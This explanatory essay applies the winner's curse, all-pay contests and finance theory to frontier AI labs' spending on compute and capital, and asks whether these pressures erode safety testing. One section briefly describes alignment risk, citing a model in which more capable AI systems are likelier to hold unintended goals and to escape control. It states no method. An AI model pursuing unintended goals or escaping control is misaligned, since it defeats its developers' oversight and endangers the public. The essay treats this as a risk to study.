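# The winner's curse in frontier AI investment and its effect on safety

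## What the winner's curse is and what AI companies are bidding for

The winner's curse is that winning bidders in an auction tend to have overestimated the prize, because the highest estimate wins. Economist Richard Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who in 1971 tried to explain why oil firms had earned so little from drilling rights they won in the Gulf of Mexico. Economists have since looked for the same pattern in book publishing, company takeovers and professional sport.

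A handful of companies are competing for the money and machinery to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody knows what AGI will be worth or when it will arrive, so the companies have to guess, and their guesses differ. Does the most money go to whoever expects the most from AGI? If so, will those people also take the most risk with safety?

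### A jar of coins

Thaler illustrates the winner's curse with a jar of coins that a teacher auctions to a class. Suppose the jar holds $100 and five students guess $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140. Their average guess is exactly right, but the highest bid wins the auction. If each student bids 10% less than they guessed, the one who guessed $140 wins with a bid of $126 and loses $26.

If the students had all bid 30 per cent below their guesses, the same student would have won at $98 and made $2, having expected to make $42. Thaler counts this as the winner's curse too, because the term covers both losing money and making less than the winner expected. The smaller-than-expected profit is easy to overlook in AI, where a company could make a large profit and still have raised its money on a forecast that was too high.

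Nobody in the class has to be foolish for this to happen, because the auction selects the highest guess. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, describe how the oil engineers realized that their company had won the tracts its own geologists were most hopeful about, rather than a fair sample of the tracts it had bid on. More rivals make the problem worse, since a guess that beats fifty others is more likely to be too high than one that beats two.

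A bidder who understands this will bid below their own estimate, because winning suggests the estimate was too high. Economists call this bid shading. It is hard to calculate how much to shade, because extra rivals are a reason to bid higher (to win at all) but also to bid lower. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written for the Nobel prize to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, reports Wilson's results that bidders should be more cautious when the value is more uncertain, and that those who know less than their rivals should bid lower still or stay out.

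If everyone shades by the right amount, the student with the highest guess still gets the jar but no longer loses money on average. If only some students do, they tend to lose the auction. For example, if the student who guessed $140 shades by 40 per cent, to $84, and the rest shade by 10 per cent, the jar goes for $108 to the student who guessed $120, who loses $8.

The curse depends on the coins having a common value, which means they are worth the same to every bidder, though nobody knows how much when bidding. A private value is the part of a prize's worth that is specific to one bidder. The Academy's example is a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where how much one person would enjoy the evening does not depend on what anyone else would pay. The highest bidder is the person who wants the dinner most, so there is no winner's curse. Most real auctions involve both kinds of value.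 Energy companies bidding for a gas field all face the same unknown quantity of gas, but a company with technology that extracts it more cheaply can sensibly pay more.

### What the labs bid for

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. To stay there, it has to keep winning investment, researchers and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models).

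A lab's forecast most plainly becomes a bid when the lab buys compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained the problem to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a lab has to order capacity before it knows how much revenue it will have to pay for it. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year after growing tenfold annually, and two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But Amodei said that a lab that ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that forecast would go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion, or if the full $1 trillion came a year later than forecast. A lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors that have the capacity to serve them.

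The size of a compute order is therefore a fair guide to how much its buyer expects from AI, or at least how much the buyer is willing to stake on it. Amodei added that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", though as a competitor he has a motive to say so. Two months earlier, he had described Anthropic's own rule at the DealBook Summit, a business conference. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, in the newsletter Sources, the company tries to buy an amount of compute it could still pay for in its 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than about nine in ten of those it thinks possible.

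This looks like bid shading, though the reasoning is slightly different. Amodei was guarding against error in Anthropic's own forecast. A bidder worried about the winner's curse would also ask why rivals, with their own forecasts, had chosen to order less. The rule also allows large orders. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations in its amended share prospectus of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

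Labs need outside money because they commit to compute before the revenue exists. Investors also compete for shares in the labs, so the sorting in the coin jar example can happen twice. The most hopeful investors pay the highest price for a lab's shares, and the most hopeful labs place the largest orders for compute. Some investors also sell compute to the labs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. A supplier in that position may finance a lab partly to sell it capacity, so its investment is a poor measure of what it thinks AGI is worth.

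AI companies also bid for researchers, who are scarce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists talent, with data and hardware, among the resources that the winner of a technology race can capture. Unlike chips, researchers choose who they work for, and someone convinced that AGI is close may prefer colleagues who agree. A lab could then fill up with optimists even if it paid no more than other labs.

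### How far AGI resembles the jar

The labs resemble the students bidding on the jar in one respect. They face much the same unknowns, and each can judge them only from its own research and sales. Amodei told Patel that he had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He was much less sure how long trillions of dollars in revenue would take to follow. It might take one or two years, or conceivably five. If customers are slow to adopt the technology, they will be slow for every lab, just as the jar's contents are the same for every student.

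But no single seller is auctioning AGI. Labs negotiate with many suppliers and investors, often in private, and several labs can raise enormous sums at the same time. They also spend over years, so a lab can check its forecast against its sales before placing the next order. That should reduce the curse, though less where a contract fixes payments far in advance.

A lab that comes second has already spent billions on chips and training, whereas a student who loses the auction for the jar pays nothing. Economists use the term "all-pay auction" for a contest in which the losers also pay. In such a contest, firms can spend too much in total without any of them overestimating the prize, because each spends partly to take the lead from the others. Heavy spending is therefore weak evidence of a winner's curse. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements,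 models the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In its cautious baseline, investment exceeds the socially efficient level by about half.

The prize also differs between labs. Part of the difference is ordinary private value. Amodei argues that Anthropic's business customers give it steadier revenue and better margins than a consumer company gets, and if so, the same chips are worth more to Anthropic. The prize also depends on who finishes first. Noahpinion's *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails* argues that AI could succeed wildly while OpenAI fails and its investors bear the losses. It reports that current or former OpenAI people dismissed worries about costs and competition because they believed OpenAI would reach AGI first. A lab can be wrong about its own chances while judging the value of AGI correctly, and only an overestimate of that value is the winner's curse in the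 strict sense.

### Alignment risk

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes serious harm. This risk is thought to grow with capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a more capable system as both more likely to have unintended goals and better able to escape control. Developers can lower the risk through testing and research before they train or release a stronger system, but that work takes time and compute.

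Much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the firm. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage. Insurance would not cover the rest either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at one lab also destroys the other labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

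According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic has a legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives directors a reason to weigh harm to outsiders, but it does not ensure that the company can pay for that harm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should push firms to prevent many types of accident, but that they neglect research into rare catastrophes because the race for market share keeps them focused on the short term. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

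### Selection, competitive pressure and financial strain

If a lab cuts its safety testing short, the winner's curse is one possible explanation. There are two others, and each requires different evidence.

Selection is the explanation that those who win capital or lead the race hold different beliefs from those who do not. For example, investors might back founders who promise AGI within two years and think misalignment unlikely, and those founders might then skip tests they consider pointless. For this to happen, optimism about the payoff must attract money and must also go together with a low estimate of the danger. The two do not always go together. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine the industry without trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, yet Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Strong evidence for selection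 would show that, before the money arrived, labs that won funding held different beliefs from labs that sought it and failed. It would also show that the optimistic labs tested less than other labs with similar debts and a similar place in the race.

According to the competitive pressure explanation, any firm in a race would take more risk, whatever it believed. A lab that wanted to test its model for three months might release it after one because a rival was about to launch. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes how this spreads when one company moves money from safety to speed and the others do the same to keep their position. Companies normally have more reason to wait when mistakes would do more harm, but they have less to gain from waiting if a rival might finish first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this point to AGI.

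Companies can race to build AGI even without being optimistic about the payoff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, the firms in its model race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Anthropic may be a real example, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as meaning that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

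If competitive pressure affects how much labs test, the same lab under the same leaders should test less when a rival gets close and more when it has a comfortable lead. A binding rule on every lab should also lead labs to resume tests they had wanted to run all along. Experimenters can vary these conditions directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-player race to test whether people's unsafe choices depend on the level of risk, their own willingness to take risks or their position in the race.

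The financial strain explanation is that debts and purchase commitments leave a firm less room to delay for safety. A lab with a large data-centre payment due in the autumn might release a model in the summer, before finishing its tests, because it needs the sales. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) describes conditions that could cause such strain. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not anyone uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice. If this explanation is right, a lab under strain should test less when payments approach or revenue disappoints, even if its leaders and its position relative to rivals have not changed. A lab with plenty of cash should not show this pattern. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, more than the $70.7 billion that EconoTimes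 reports as due within a year.

One cause can also lead to another. An optimistic lab signs larger contracts, and a few years later those contracts may prevent it from waiting. Anyone who looked only at the later year would blame the debt and miss the optimistic forecast that led to it. Evidence is hardest to find about the cautious labs that asked for less money, or asked and did not get it. Most of them never reached the frontier, and few people recorded what they believed.

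## Auction and contest theory: when the highest bidder overpays

In the coin jar example, the students' guesses were right on average, but the winner still lost money. How much a winner stands to lose depends on how widely the estimates vary and how many people bid. A simple model gives the exact amount.

### How large the winner's curse is

Suppose a prize has the same value, v, for every bidder. Each bidder's estimate is v plus an error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e. The errors average zero, so nobody is biased towards optimism.

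If there are n bidders, their errors fall at random along a line from −e to e and divide it into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 2e/(n + 1). The highest error is one gap below e, so the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of e − 2e/(n + 1), or e(n − 1)/(n + 1).

For example, suppose five companies bid for a prize worth $100 billion and e is $40 billion, so their estimates fall between $60 billion and $140 billion. The highest estimate averages $126.7 billion. If every company bids its full estimate, the winner loses $26.7 billion on average. If every company bids $40 billion below its estimate, the same company wins, but it pays $86.7 billion and earns $13.3 billion. The same calculation for other numbers of bidders gives these averages:

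| Bidders | Highest estimate | Winner's result if all bid their estimate | Winner's result if all bid $40bn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $113.3bn | −$13.3bn | +$26.7bn |
| 5 | $126.7bn | −$26.7bn | +$13.3bn |
| 10 | $132.7bn | −$32.7bn | +$7.3bn |
| 50 | $138.4bn | −$38.4bn | +$1.6bn |

The more rivals a bidder faces, the further below its own estimate it should bid. If everyone bids $26.7 billion below their estimate, the winner breaks even with five bidders but loses about $6 billion with ten.

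In a sealed auction where the winner pays its own bid, the $40 billion discount is the best choice for each company if the others use it too and no company knows anything about the value beyond its own estimate. With five bidders, $26.7 billion of the discount corrects for the overestimate that winning implies, and the other $13.3 billion is profit. With ten bidders, the correction rises to $32.7 billion and the profit falls to $7.3 billion because there is more competition. These changes cancel out in this model, so the best bid stays the same, but they might not cancel out with other patterns of error.

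These figures all assume that the companies shade their bids equally. Suppose instead that four of the five take $40 billion off their estimates and the fifth bids its full estimate. The fifth company's estimates are no higher on average than the others', but it wins about 69 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, and loses about $11 billion on average when it wins. So an auction can favour bidders who fail to correct for winning as well as bidders who happen to have high estimates. A lab could outbid its rivals for capital for either reason.

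### What information does to the price

In 1969 Robert Wilson worked out how far rational bidders should shade their bids for a common-value prize, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020). In 1977 he showed that, under his assumptions, the price approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows, even though each bidder knows only a little about that value (Klemperer, *A Survey of Auction Theory*, 2004). In the worked example, the price likewise approaches the true value when everyone shades by $40 billion, averaging $86.7 billion with five bidders, $92.7 billion with ten and $98.4 billion with fifty.

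A winning bid can accurately estimate a prize's value even when the company that made it is very unsure of that value. Milgrom and Weber (1982) point out in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that the winning bid also shows that every loser had a lower estimate, which is a lot of information when there are many losers. The bid is accurate only if very high estimates are nearly impossible when the prize is worth little. If investors in AI bid as Wilson's bidders do, a very high price for a lab's shares would be a reasonable estimate of their value and not a sign of excess.

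Milgrom and Weber also found that a seller with private information about the prize gets the highest price on average by always reporting all of it, and concluded that "honesty is the best policy". Suppose the seller of the $100 billion prize publishes a report that halves the bidders' errors, so that e falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. Five careful bidders now need to shade their bids by only $20 billion, and the average price rises from $86.7 billion to $93.3 billion. The report also cuts the loss of a careless winner who bids its full estimate from $26.7 billion to $13.3 billion.

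The seller cannot do better by publishing only good news if buyers know it does this, because they will treat silence as a bad sign. Buyers must also be able to trust what the seller does report.

Open bidding has a similar effect, because bidders learn from seeing when their rivals drop out. Milgrom and Weber found that open auctions should therefore bring in higher prices than sealed ones. Economists call the general idea the linkage principle. Klemperer explains that a winner's profit comes from knowing something the others do not, so the profit shrinks when the price depends more on what the others know.

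When a lab sells shares, a prospectus with audited accounts should bring investors' estimates of the lab's value closer together, which makes a severe winner's curse less likely. However, accounts mostly describe current revenue, while much of the disagreement about a lab's value concerns AGI.

A bidder with good information may still make no profit if a rival has the same information. Milgrom and Weber describe an auction in which two bidders share an accurate estimate and a third has a worse estimate of its own. The two well-informed bidders bid against each other until neither makes a profit, while the third may still make one. An investor who relies on the same published forecasts as everyone else is in the position of the first two, however good the forecasts are.

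### When one bidder has a small advantage

The models so far treat all bidders alike. Klemperer (1997) uses a classroom game in *Almost Common Value Auctions* to show how much a small difference between bidders can matter. Two players each look in their own wallet, then bid in an open auction for the combined contents of both. A sensible player stays in until the price reaches twice what is in their own wallet, because if the other player, following the same rule, quits at that price, both wallets hold the same amount and the prize is worth exactly the price. With $60 in one wallet and $40 in the other, the player with $40 quits at $80 and the other pays $80 for $100.

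If one player gets a small bonus for winning, she can stay in the bidding slightly longer. Her rival should then be more worried about beating her, because when she quits at a given price, her wallet holds less than it would if she had no bonus. The rival therefore quits earlier, which makes winning less worrying for the first player, so she stays in longer still, and the process repeats. In theory, a slight advantage can let one player win almost every time. If bidding is costly, the rival may not take part at all.

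A small advantage can keep the price low, so the bidder who has it may underpay. The same logic applies to a takeover bidder that already owns a few shares in its target. It could also apply to cloud companies that invest in AI labs, because they get some of their money back when the labs buy computing power from them. If an investment fund outbids a cloud company for a lab's shares, the fund should ask why a buyer with an extra reason to pay thought the price was too high.

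This effect may not be large in AI, for two reasons. First, investors usually negotiate with labs in private, and Klemperer notes that a small advantage makes only a small difference in a sealed auction. Second, the effect may be weaker in practice than in theory. *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* reports that no experiment has produced the explosive version, even with players who had learned to avoid the ordinary winner's curse. It suggests that the theorists had overlooked other ways rational players could bid.

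### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

Bidders who offer sufficiently less than their estimates of an item's value avoid the winner's curse, so the curse requires a mistake as well as uncertainty. Uncertainty about what AGI is worth therefore doesn't by itself show that AI investors are subject to it.

The objection applies to beliefs as well as to prices. Suppose a company in the five-bidder example wins with an estimate of $126.7 billion. If it reasons correctly, it infers that its rivals' estimates were lower and revises its own down to $100 billion. A lab that did the same after raising more money than anyone else would end up with a realistic forecast. The worry about safety therefore applies only to a lab that wins because it is optimistic and then stays optimistic.

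Bidders might overpay because they don't adjust their bids for the winner's curse at all. They might also understand the curse but trust their own forecasts too much. If all five companies think e is $20 billion when it is really $40 billion, they each bid only $20 billion below their estimates, and the winner pays $106.7 billion for a prize worth $100 billion.

Practice should help people correct such errors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that the theory mainly describes players who have learned from experience or have some other way of coordinating their expectations, and that inexperienced bidders in experiments often overpay. An oil company bids on many tracts and can compare its estimates with the oil it finds. An AI lab can check its revenue forecasts every quarter, but it can't yet check its estimate of what AGI is worth, because nobody has built AGI.

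Bid shading also does not correct an error that all bidders share. Suppose all five companies expect customers to adopt AI too quickly, which adds $30 billion to every estimate, and their separate errors are only plus or minus $10 billion. The highest estimate averages $136.7 billion. Everyone shades by $10 billion, as they should for separate errors of that size, and the winner still loses $26.7 billion on average, the same as when five unbiased companies did not shade. In this case, however, all five bid more than the true value of $100 billion, so any of them would have overpaid. Evidence that the whole AI industry was too hopeful would therefore not show that the most hopeful lab won.

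### Overspending without any mistake

In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, companies can spend too much even when they know exactly what the prize is worth. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out how much rational bidders spend. Economists use the same model for lobbying, political campaigns and research races.

Suppose a prize is worth $100 billion to each of two companies, and both know it. Neither can settle on a fixed amount to spend, because a rival who could predict it would spend slightly more and win. Instead, each picks an amount at random, with every figure from zero to $100 billion equally likely. A company that spends $30 billion then has a 30 per cent chance of winning $100 billion, so it gets back $30 billion on average. Any other amount up to $100 billion also breaks even on average, so neither company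 can do better by changing its plan.

On average, each company spends $50 billion and the two together spend $100 billion, as much as the prize is worth, so neither expects a profit. Economists call this full rent dissipation, because the cost of competing uses up the whole gain. Half the time, the two companies spend more than $100 billion. Adding more equally strong companies does not change the average total. With three companies there are many possible patterns of spending, including some in which one company stays out, but Baye and colleagues prove that the expected total is $100 billion in all of them.

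Spending falls when the companies are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth $200 billion to one company and $100 billion to the other. The weaker company will never spend more than $100 billion, so the stronger one has no reason to either. The stronger company picks an amount up to that limit at random, with every amount equally likely. The weaker company spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks the same way. The stronger company wins 75 per cent of the time. It spends $50 billion on average and its rival spends $25 billion, for a total of $75 billion. The stronger company expects a profit of $100 billion and the weaker one expects none.

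Baye and colleagues point out that a higher value can also represent greater ability, since an abler competitor gets more from each dollar. The theory therefore predicts that all labs will spend heavily when they are closely matched, and that a clear leader will discourage the others.

The unequal contest can also show the effect of optimism. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion to both companies, but one wrongly believes it is worth $200 billion, and its rival knows this. Both behave as before. The optimist wins 75 per cent of the time, so it gets an average of $75 billion in real value and spends an average of $50 billion. It makes $25 billion, while two realistic companies would have made nothing, because its optimism leads its rival to spend less. The most optimistic company usually wins this contest, as the selection explanation says, but it does not suffer the winner's curse. If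 both companies wrongly believe the prize is worth $200 billion, they spend a combined average of $200 billion on a prize worth $100 billion.

In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender always wins. *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2000) treats this assumption only as a starting point. It is too strong for research, where a smaller lab may have the better idea. A contest success function instead calculates each competitor's chance of winning from everyone's spending. In the simplest form of the best-known one, from the economist Gordon Tullock, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that spends $20 billion out of $80 billion has a 25% chance of winning.

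Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives how much rational competitors spend. If n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. For a $100 billion prize, two companies spend $25 billion each, or half the prize in total. Five spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total, and ten spend $9 billion each, or $90 billion. Each company expects some profit, $4 billion in the five-company case, because spending slightly more than a rival doesn't guarantee victory.

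Tullock's general formula raises each company's spending to a power before working out the shares. A power of zero makes the contest a pure lottery. As the power increases, spending matters more, and at the extreme the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

Each company in these contests ignores how much its spending reduces its rivals' chances of winning. *The AI investment race* bases its estimate of over-investment in AI on the same mechanism. The patent races that Gan builds on are also contests, and in models of AI races, competitors can also give up safety for speed.

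### How to tell a contest from a winner's curse

The winner's curse and the all-pay contest differ most clearly in who loses money. When the five companies in the first example bid their full estimates, the winner loses $26.7 billion and the other four lose nothing. In the all-pay auction between two equal companies, the winner spends about $67 billion on average and makes a profit of $33 billion, while the loser spends $33 billion and gets nothing. So if the leading AI lab makes a good profit and the labs behind it go bankrupt, a contest is the more likely explanation. If the leader paid so much that it would have done better to let a rival win, a winner's curse is more likely.

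Forecasts made before the money was spent would help to distinguish a winner's curse from a contest between well-informed companies. In a winner's curse, the winner's forecast of the prize is too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of bidders. In a contest between well-informed companies, the forecasts are right on average however much the companies spend. In a Tullock contest, each company also spends less as more rivals join, although total spending rises.

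Better information about the prize reduces a winner's curse because it brings bidders' estimates closer together. It would not have helped the companies in the all-pay auction, which already knew everything about the prize. Only an agreement to spend less would have helped them.

Fortune (2026) reports on contest modelling by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In the model, the AI industry's total payoff minus its investment falls as competition pushes spending up, and could become negative in adverse scenarios. Such a loss would not prove that anyone had been too optimistic, because rational companies in an all-pay auction also lose money as a group about half the time.

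The two problems can occur together. Labs might overestimate AGI's value and also spend heavily to stop each other from getting it. Since the race to AGI may happen only once, observers may not be able to average over many races to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

### How well AI investment fits the models

Compute is only partly a common-value asset. The BIS finds that some large AI companies are active in every part of the supply chain, from computing power to applications, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little outside business in chips or cloud services. If its AI models disappoint, a cloud company can rent spare data centres to other customers, but a company that mainly sells models has fewer ways to recover its money. The same data centre is therefore worth more to the cloud company, so a high bid from it may be sensible.

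This difference would shrink in a general slump, because the rent that anyone would pay for spare chips would fall if demand for AI fell everywhere. Compute therefore comes closest to having a common value in the scenario where overbidding would do the most damage.

Companies can see some of each other's bids. Amazon told investors it planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, $50 billion more than analysts expected, and Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion, up from $91.4 billion in 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. These announcements make AI investment look more like an open auction than a sealed one, which should weaken the winner's curse.

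But a rival's spending is evidence of the prize's value only if it reflects the rival's own estimate. Alphabet might spend more because its research looks promising, or because Amazon is spending more. If Amazon's managers then took Alphabet's increase as new evidence that AI is valuable, they might only be seeing a response to their own earlier decision. In the open auction that Milgrom and Weber study, bidders learn mainly from the prices at which others quit, but AI companies announce their spending plans much more readily than the point at which they would give up.

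A bidder in a sealed auction decides once, whereas a lab can slow down or leave the race. Economists model this as a war of attrition, in which each competitor keeps paying until it quits and the last one left wins. Klemperer shows that when there are many competitors, all but the two who value the prize most should quit almost immediately. The others can expect to lose, so they have no reason to keep paying.

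The prediction assumes that competitors who quit stop paying. Klemperer also describes versions in which those who quit keep paying some of the cost until the contest ends. If they pay as much as those who stay, quitting saves them nothing. AI labs fall between these two cases. A lab that gave up could stop training new models, but it would still owe money under its long-term compute contracts unless it found someone to take them over. Such contracts may keep weak competitors in the race for longer. Investors could also end the race for everyone. Fortune reports a BIS warning that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of finance.

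The biggest difference between AI and an oil lease is that spending can change the prize. An oil company's bid does not put more oil in the ground, but money spent on AI pays for research and data centres that can make the technology more valuable. Corchón includes this possibility in a version of the Tullock contest. Suppose five companies compete for a prize that starts at $100 billion and grows by 50 cents for every dollar they spend. They spend $160 billion in total, compared with $80 billion if the prize were fixed, and the prize grows to $180 billion. Each company expects a profit of $4 billion in either case, because total spending and the prize both rise by $80 billion.

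This makes it harder to judge afterwards whether a lab was too optimistic. A forecast that was too high when the lab made it could turn out to be accurate because it attracted the money that improved the technology.

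## Finance theory: when capital goes to the most optimistic firm

The bidders in auction and contest models already have money to spend, but most AI labs have to raise it first. Raising money can favour optimism in two ways. The most optimistic investors may set the price of a lab's shares, and the most optimistic founders may be the ones who ask for money.

### How optimists set the price

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that shares become overpriced when investors disagree about their value and few of them can bet against the company. The usual way to do so is short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, profiting if the price has fallen. Investors who can't sell short can only stay away from shares they think are too expensive, so the price depends on the people who want to buy.

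Suppose a lab raises money by selling three equal blocks of shares. Ten investors study the same accounts. The most sceptical thinks a block is worth $1 billion, the next thinks $2 billion, and so on up to $10 billion, for an average of $5.5 billion. Each investor can buy only one block, and none can sell short. The lab can charge up to $8 billion a block, because three investors think a block is worth at least that much. At that price, each buyer overpays by $2.5 billion if the average estimate is right. The price would be the same if the other seven investors thought the shares were worthless.

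Changing one condition at a time gives these prices:

| Condition | Highest price per block |
|---|---|
| Three blocks for sale, no short selling | $8bn |
| Same average, but estimates half as far apart | $6.75bn |
| The three most sceptical investors each sell one block short | $5bn |
| The lab needs money from seven investors | $4bn |

Short selling lowers the price because buyers then have to take six blocks instead of three. The last row matters for AI because frontier labs need so much money. A lab that needs money from most investors in the market can't charge what the most optimistic ones would pay.

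Miller's buyers resemble the student who won the jar of coins. A buyer who understood the winner's curse would offer less if they thought other people's doubts contained information. But investors in AI often see the same test results and sales figures and disagree about what they mean. An investor who thinks the sceptics have misread the evidence has little reason to offer less.

*Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tests Miller's argument on listed shares and finds significant overvaluation where investors disagree strongly and short selling is also limited. Other researchers, using different measures of disagreement, have found no such effect.

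Over-optimistic investors may stay in the market in the long run despite their losses, as Miller (2000) explains in *Equilibrium with divergence of opinion*. Because they overestimate returns, they put more of their money into risky assets, which pay more on average, and the extra return can make up for their poor choices. In Miller's model, they keep a stable share of total wealth.

### Buying in order to resell

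An investor may also pay more than they think a share is worth, if they expect to sell it to someone keener. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, show how this works with a share that pays either $1 or nothing each year. Two groups of investors have the same information but disagree about what it implies:

| Chance of a dividend next year | Group A | Group B |
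|---|---|---|
| After a year with no dividend | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| After a year with a dividend | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Both groups value a dollar next year at 75 cents today. After a year with no dividend, group A would pay $1.33 for a share it had to keep forever, and group B would pay $1.45. Yet group A buys at the market price of $1.85.

Group A pays this much because it expects to sell. If the company pays a dividend next year, group B will become excited and push the price up to $2.08, although group A will then think the share is worth only $1.22 to keep. Group B pays $2.08 for a share it values at $1.91 because it expects to sell to group A after the next year without a dividend. Each group expects to profit by selling to the other at a price it thinks the other is wrong to pay.

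The result depends on a ban on short selling. Without one, the less optimistic group could sell borrowed shares, and the number of shares for sale would no longer be fixed.

If early investors in a lab behave like group A, a high share price doesn't show that they believe in AGI. They may be buying only because they expect a successful product launch to impress later investors. The lab can still raise capital on forecasts that many of its shareholders doubt.

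### Optimists with borrowed money

In the ten-investor example, the most hopeful investor could buy only one block. Borrowing removes that limit. John Geanakoplos, an economist and a partner in an investment fund, set out a theory of such borrowing in 2000. *Booms, Busts, and the Leverage Cycle* (2009) describes his argument that some investors, whom he called natural buyers, value an asset more than others do. These investors can buy enough to push prices to extremes when lenders ask for little money up front, but they have to sell in a hurry when lenders ask for more.

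Suppose the investor who values a block at $10 billion has $10 billion and borrows another $20 billion to buy all three blocks at $10 billion each. If the lenders then want their money back, the investor has to sell all three blocks. The next three buyers, using their own money, will all buy only at $7 billion or less per block. The sale raises $21 billion, which leaves the investor with $1 billion after repaying the loan. The price has fallen by 30 per cent although nobody has changed their mind about the lab.

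In slides for testimony, Geanakoplos (2010) worried that so few buyers have so much effect on prices at the top of a boom, and asked, "What if they are crazy?" He also warned that projects funded during booms can look ridiculous afterwards, which is costly when nobody can reverse the investment. A data centre full of chips, for example, is hard to turn back into money. A lab whose backers had borrowed heavily could also lose its funding without any bad news about AI. Its investors' earlier optimism would then have put its managers under financial strain.

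### Which founders ask for money

In *The borrower's curse*, de Meza and Southey (1996) attribute overoptimism to entrepreneurs rather than investors. They assume that lenders are well informed and that the people starting businesses are naive. They argue that excessive optimists tend to dominate among new entrants, which would explain why so many small businesses fail and why they rely on bank loans.

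Suppose a type of company has a 20 per cent chance of success, and starting one is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent. If everyone judged the odds correctly, nobody would start one. If people's guesses vary, those who guess more than 40 per cent will apply for loans, and all of them will be wrong. A bank that knows the true odds can still make money by requiring enough collateral. The founders bear the loss, so de Meza and Southey call this a borrower's curse.

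*Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy* (Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers, 2004) models would-be founders who have equal ability and differ only in how much they overrate their chances. Only those above a certain level of optimism apply for a loan. The most optimistic also work hardest, so they are more likely to succeed than the others, though less likely than they think. In a frontier lab, this extra effort could make an optimistic forecast partly come true.

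Landier and Thesmar's *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* compares founders' self-selection to the winner's curse, since people who give up other opportunities to start a company tend to be those who overestimate its prospects. This can happen even if people aren't optimistic in general. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* shows mathematically that too many people can start businesses even when all potential founders are underconfident, because some will still misjudge an opportunity.

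Surveys of founders fit this account. In 1988 Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported that, of about 3,000 entrepreneurs, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Coelho and colleagues note that only 39 per cent thought a business like theirs was likely to succeed. However, founders may give confident answers to impress an interviewer, and someone who has already started a business has reasons to believe in it.

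Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, avoid part of this problem by measuring people's optimism while they were still employees. Among those who later became self-employed, people with above-average optimism earned about 30 per cent less than those with below-average optimism, after allowing for earlier pay. Among those who stayed employees, the optimists earned more. This suggests that the self-employed optimists earned less because they had started businesses they should have avoided, not simply because they were less able. However, these were mostly ordinary self-employed people, and the founders of an AI lab have to convince far more demanding backers.

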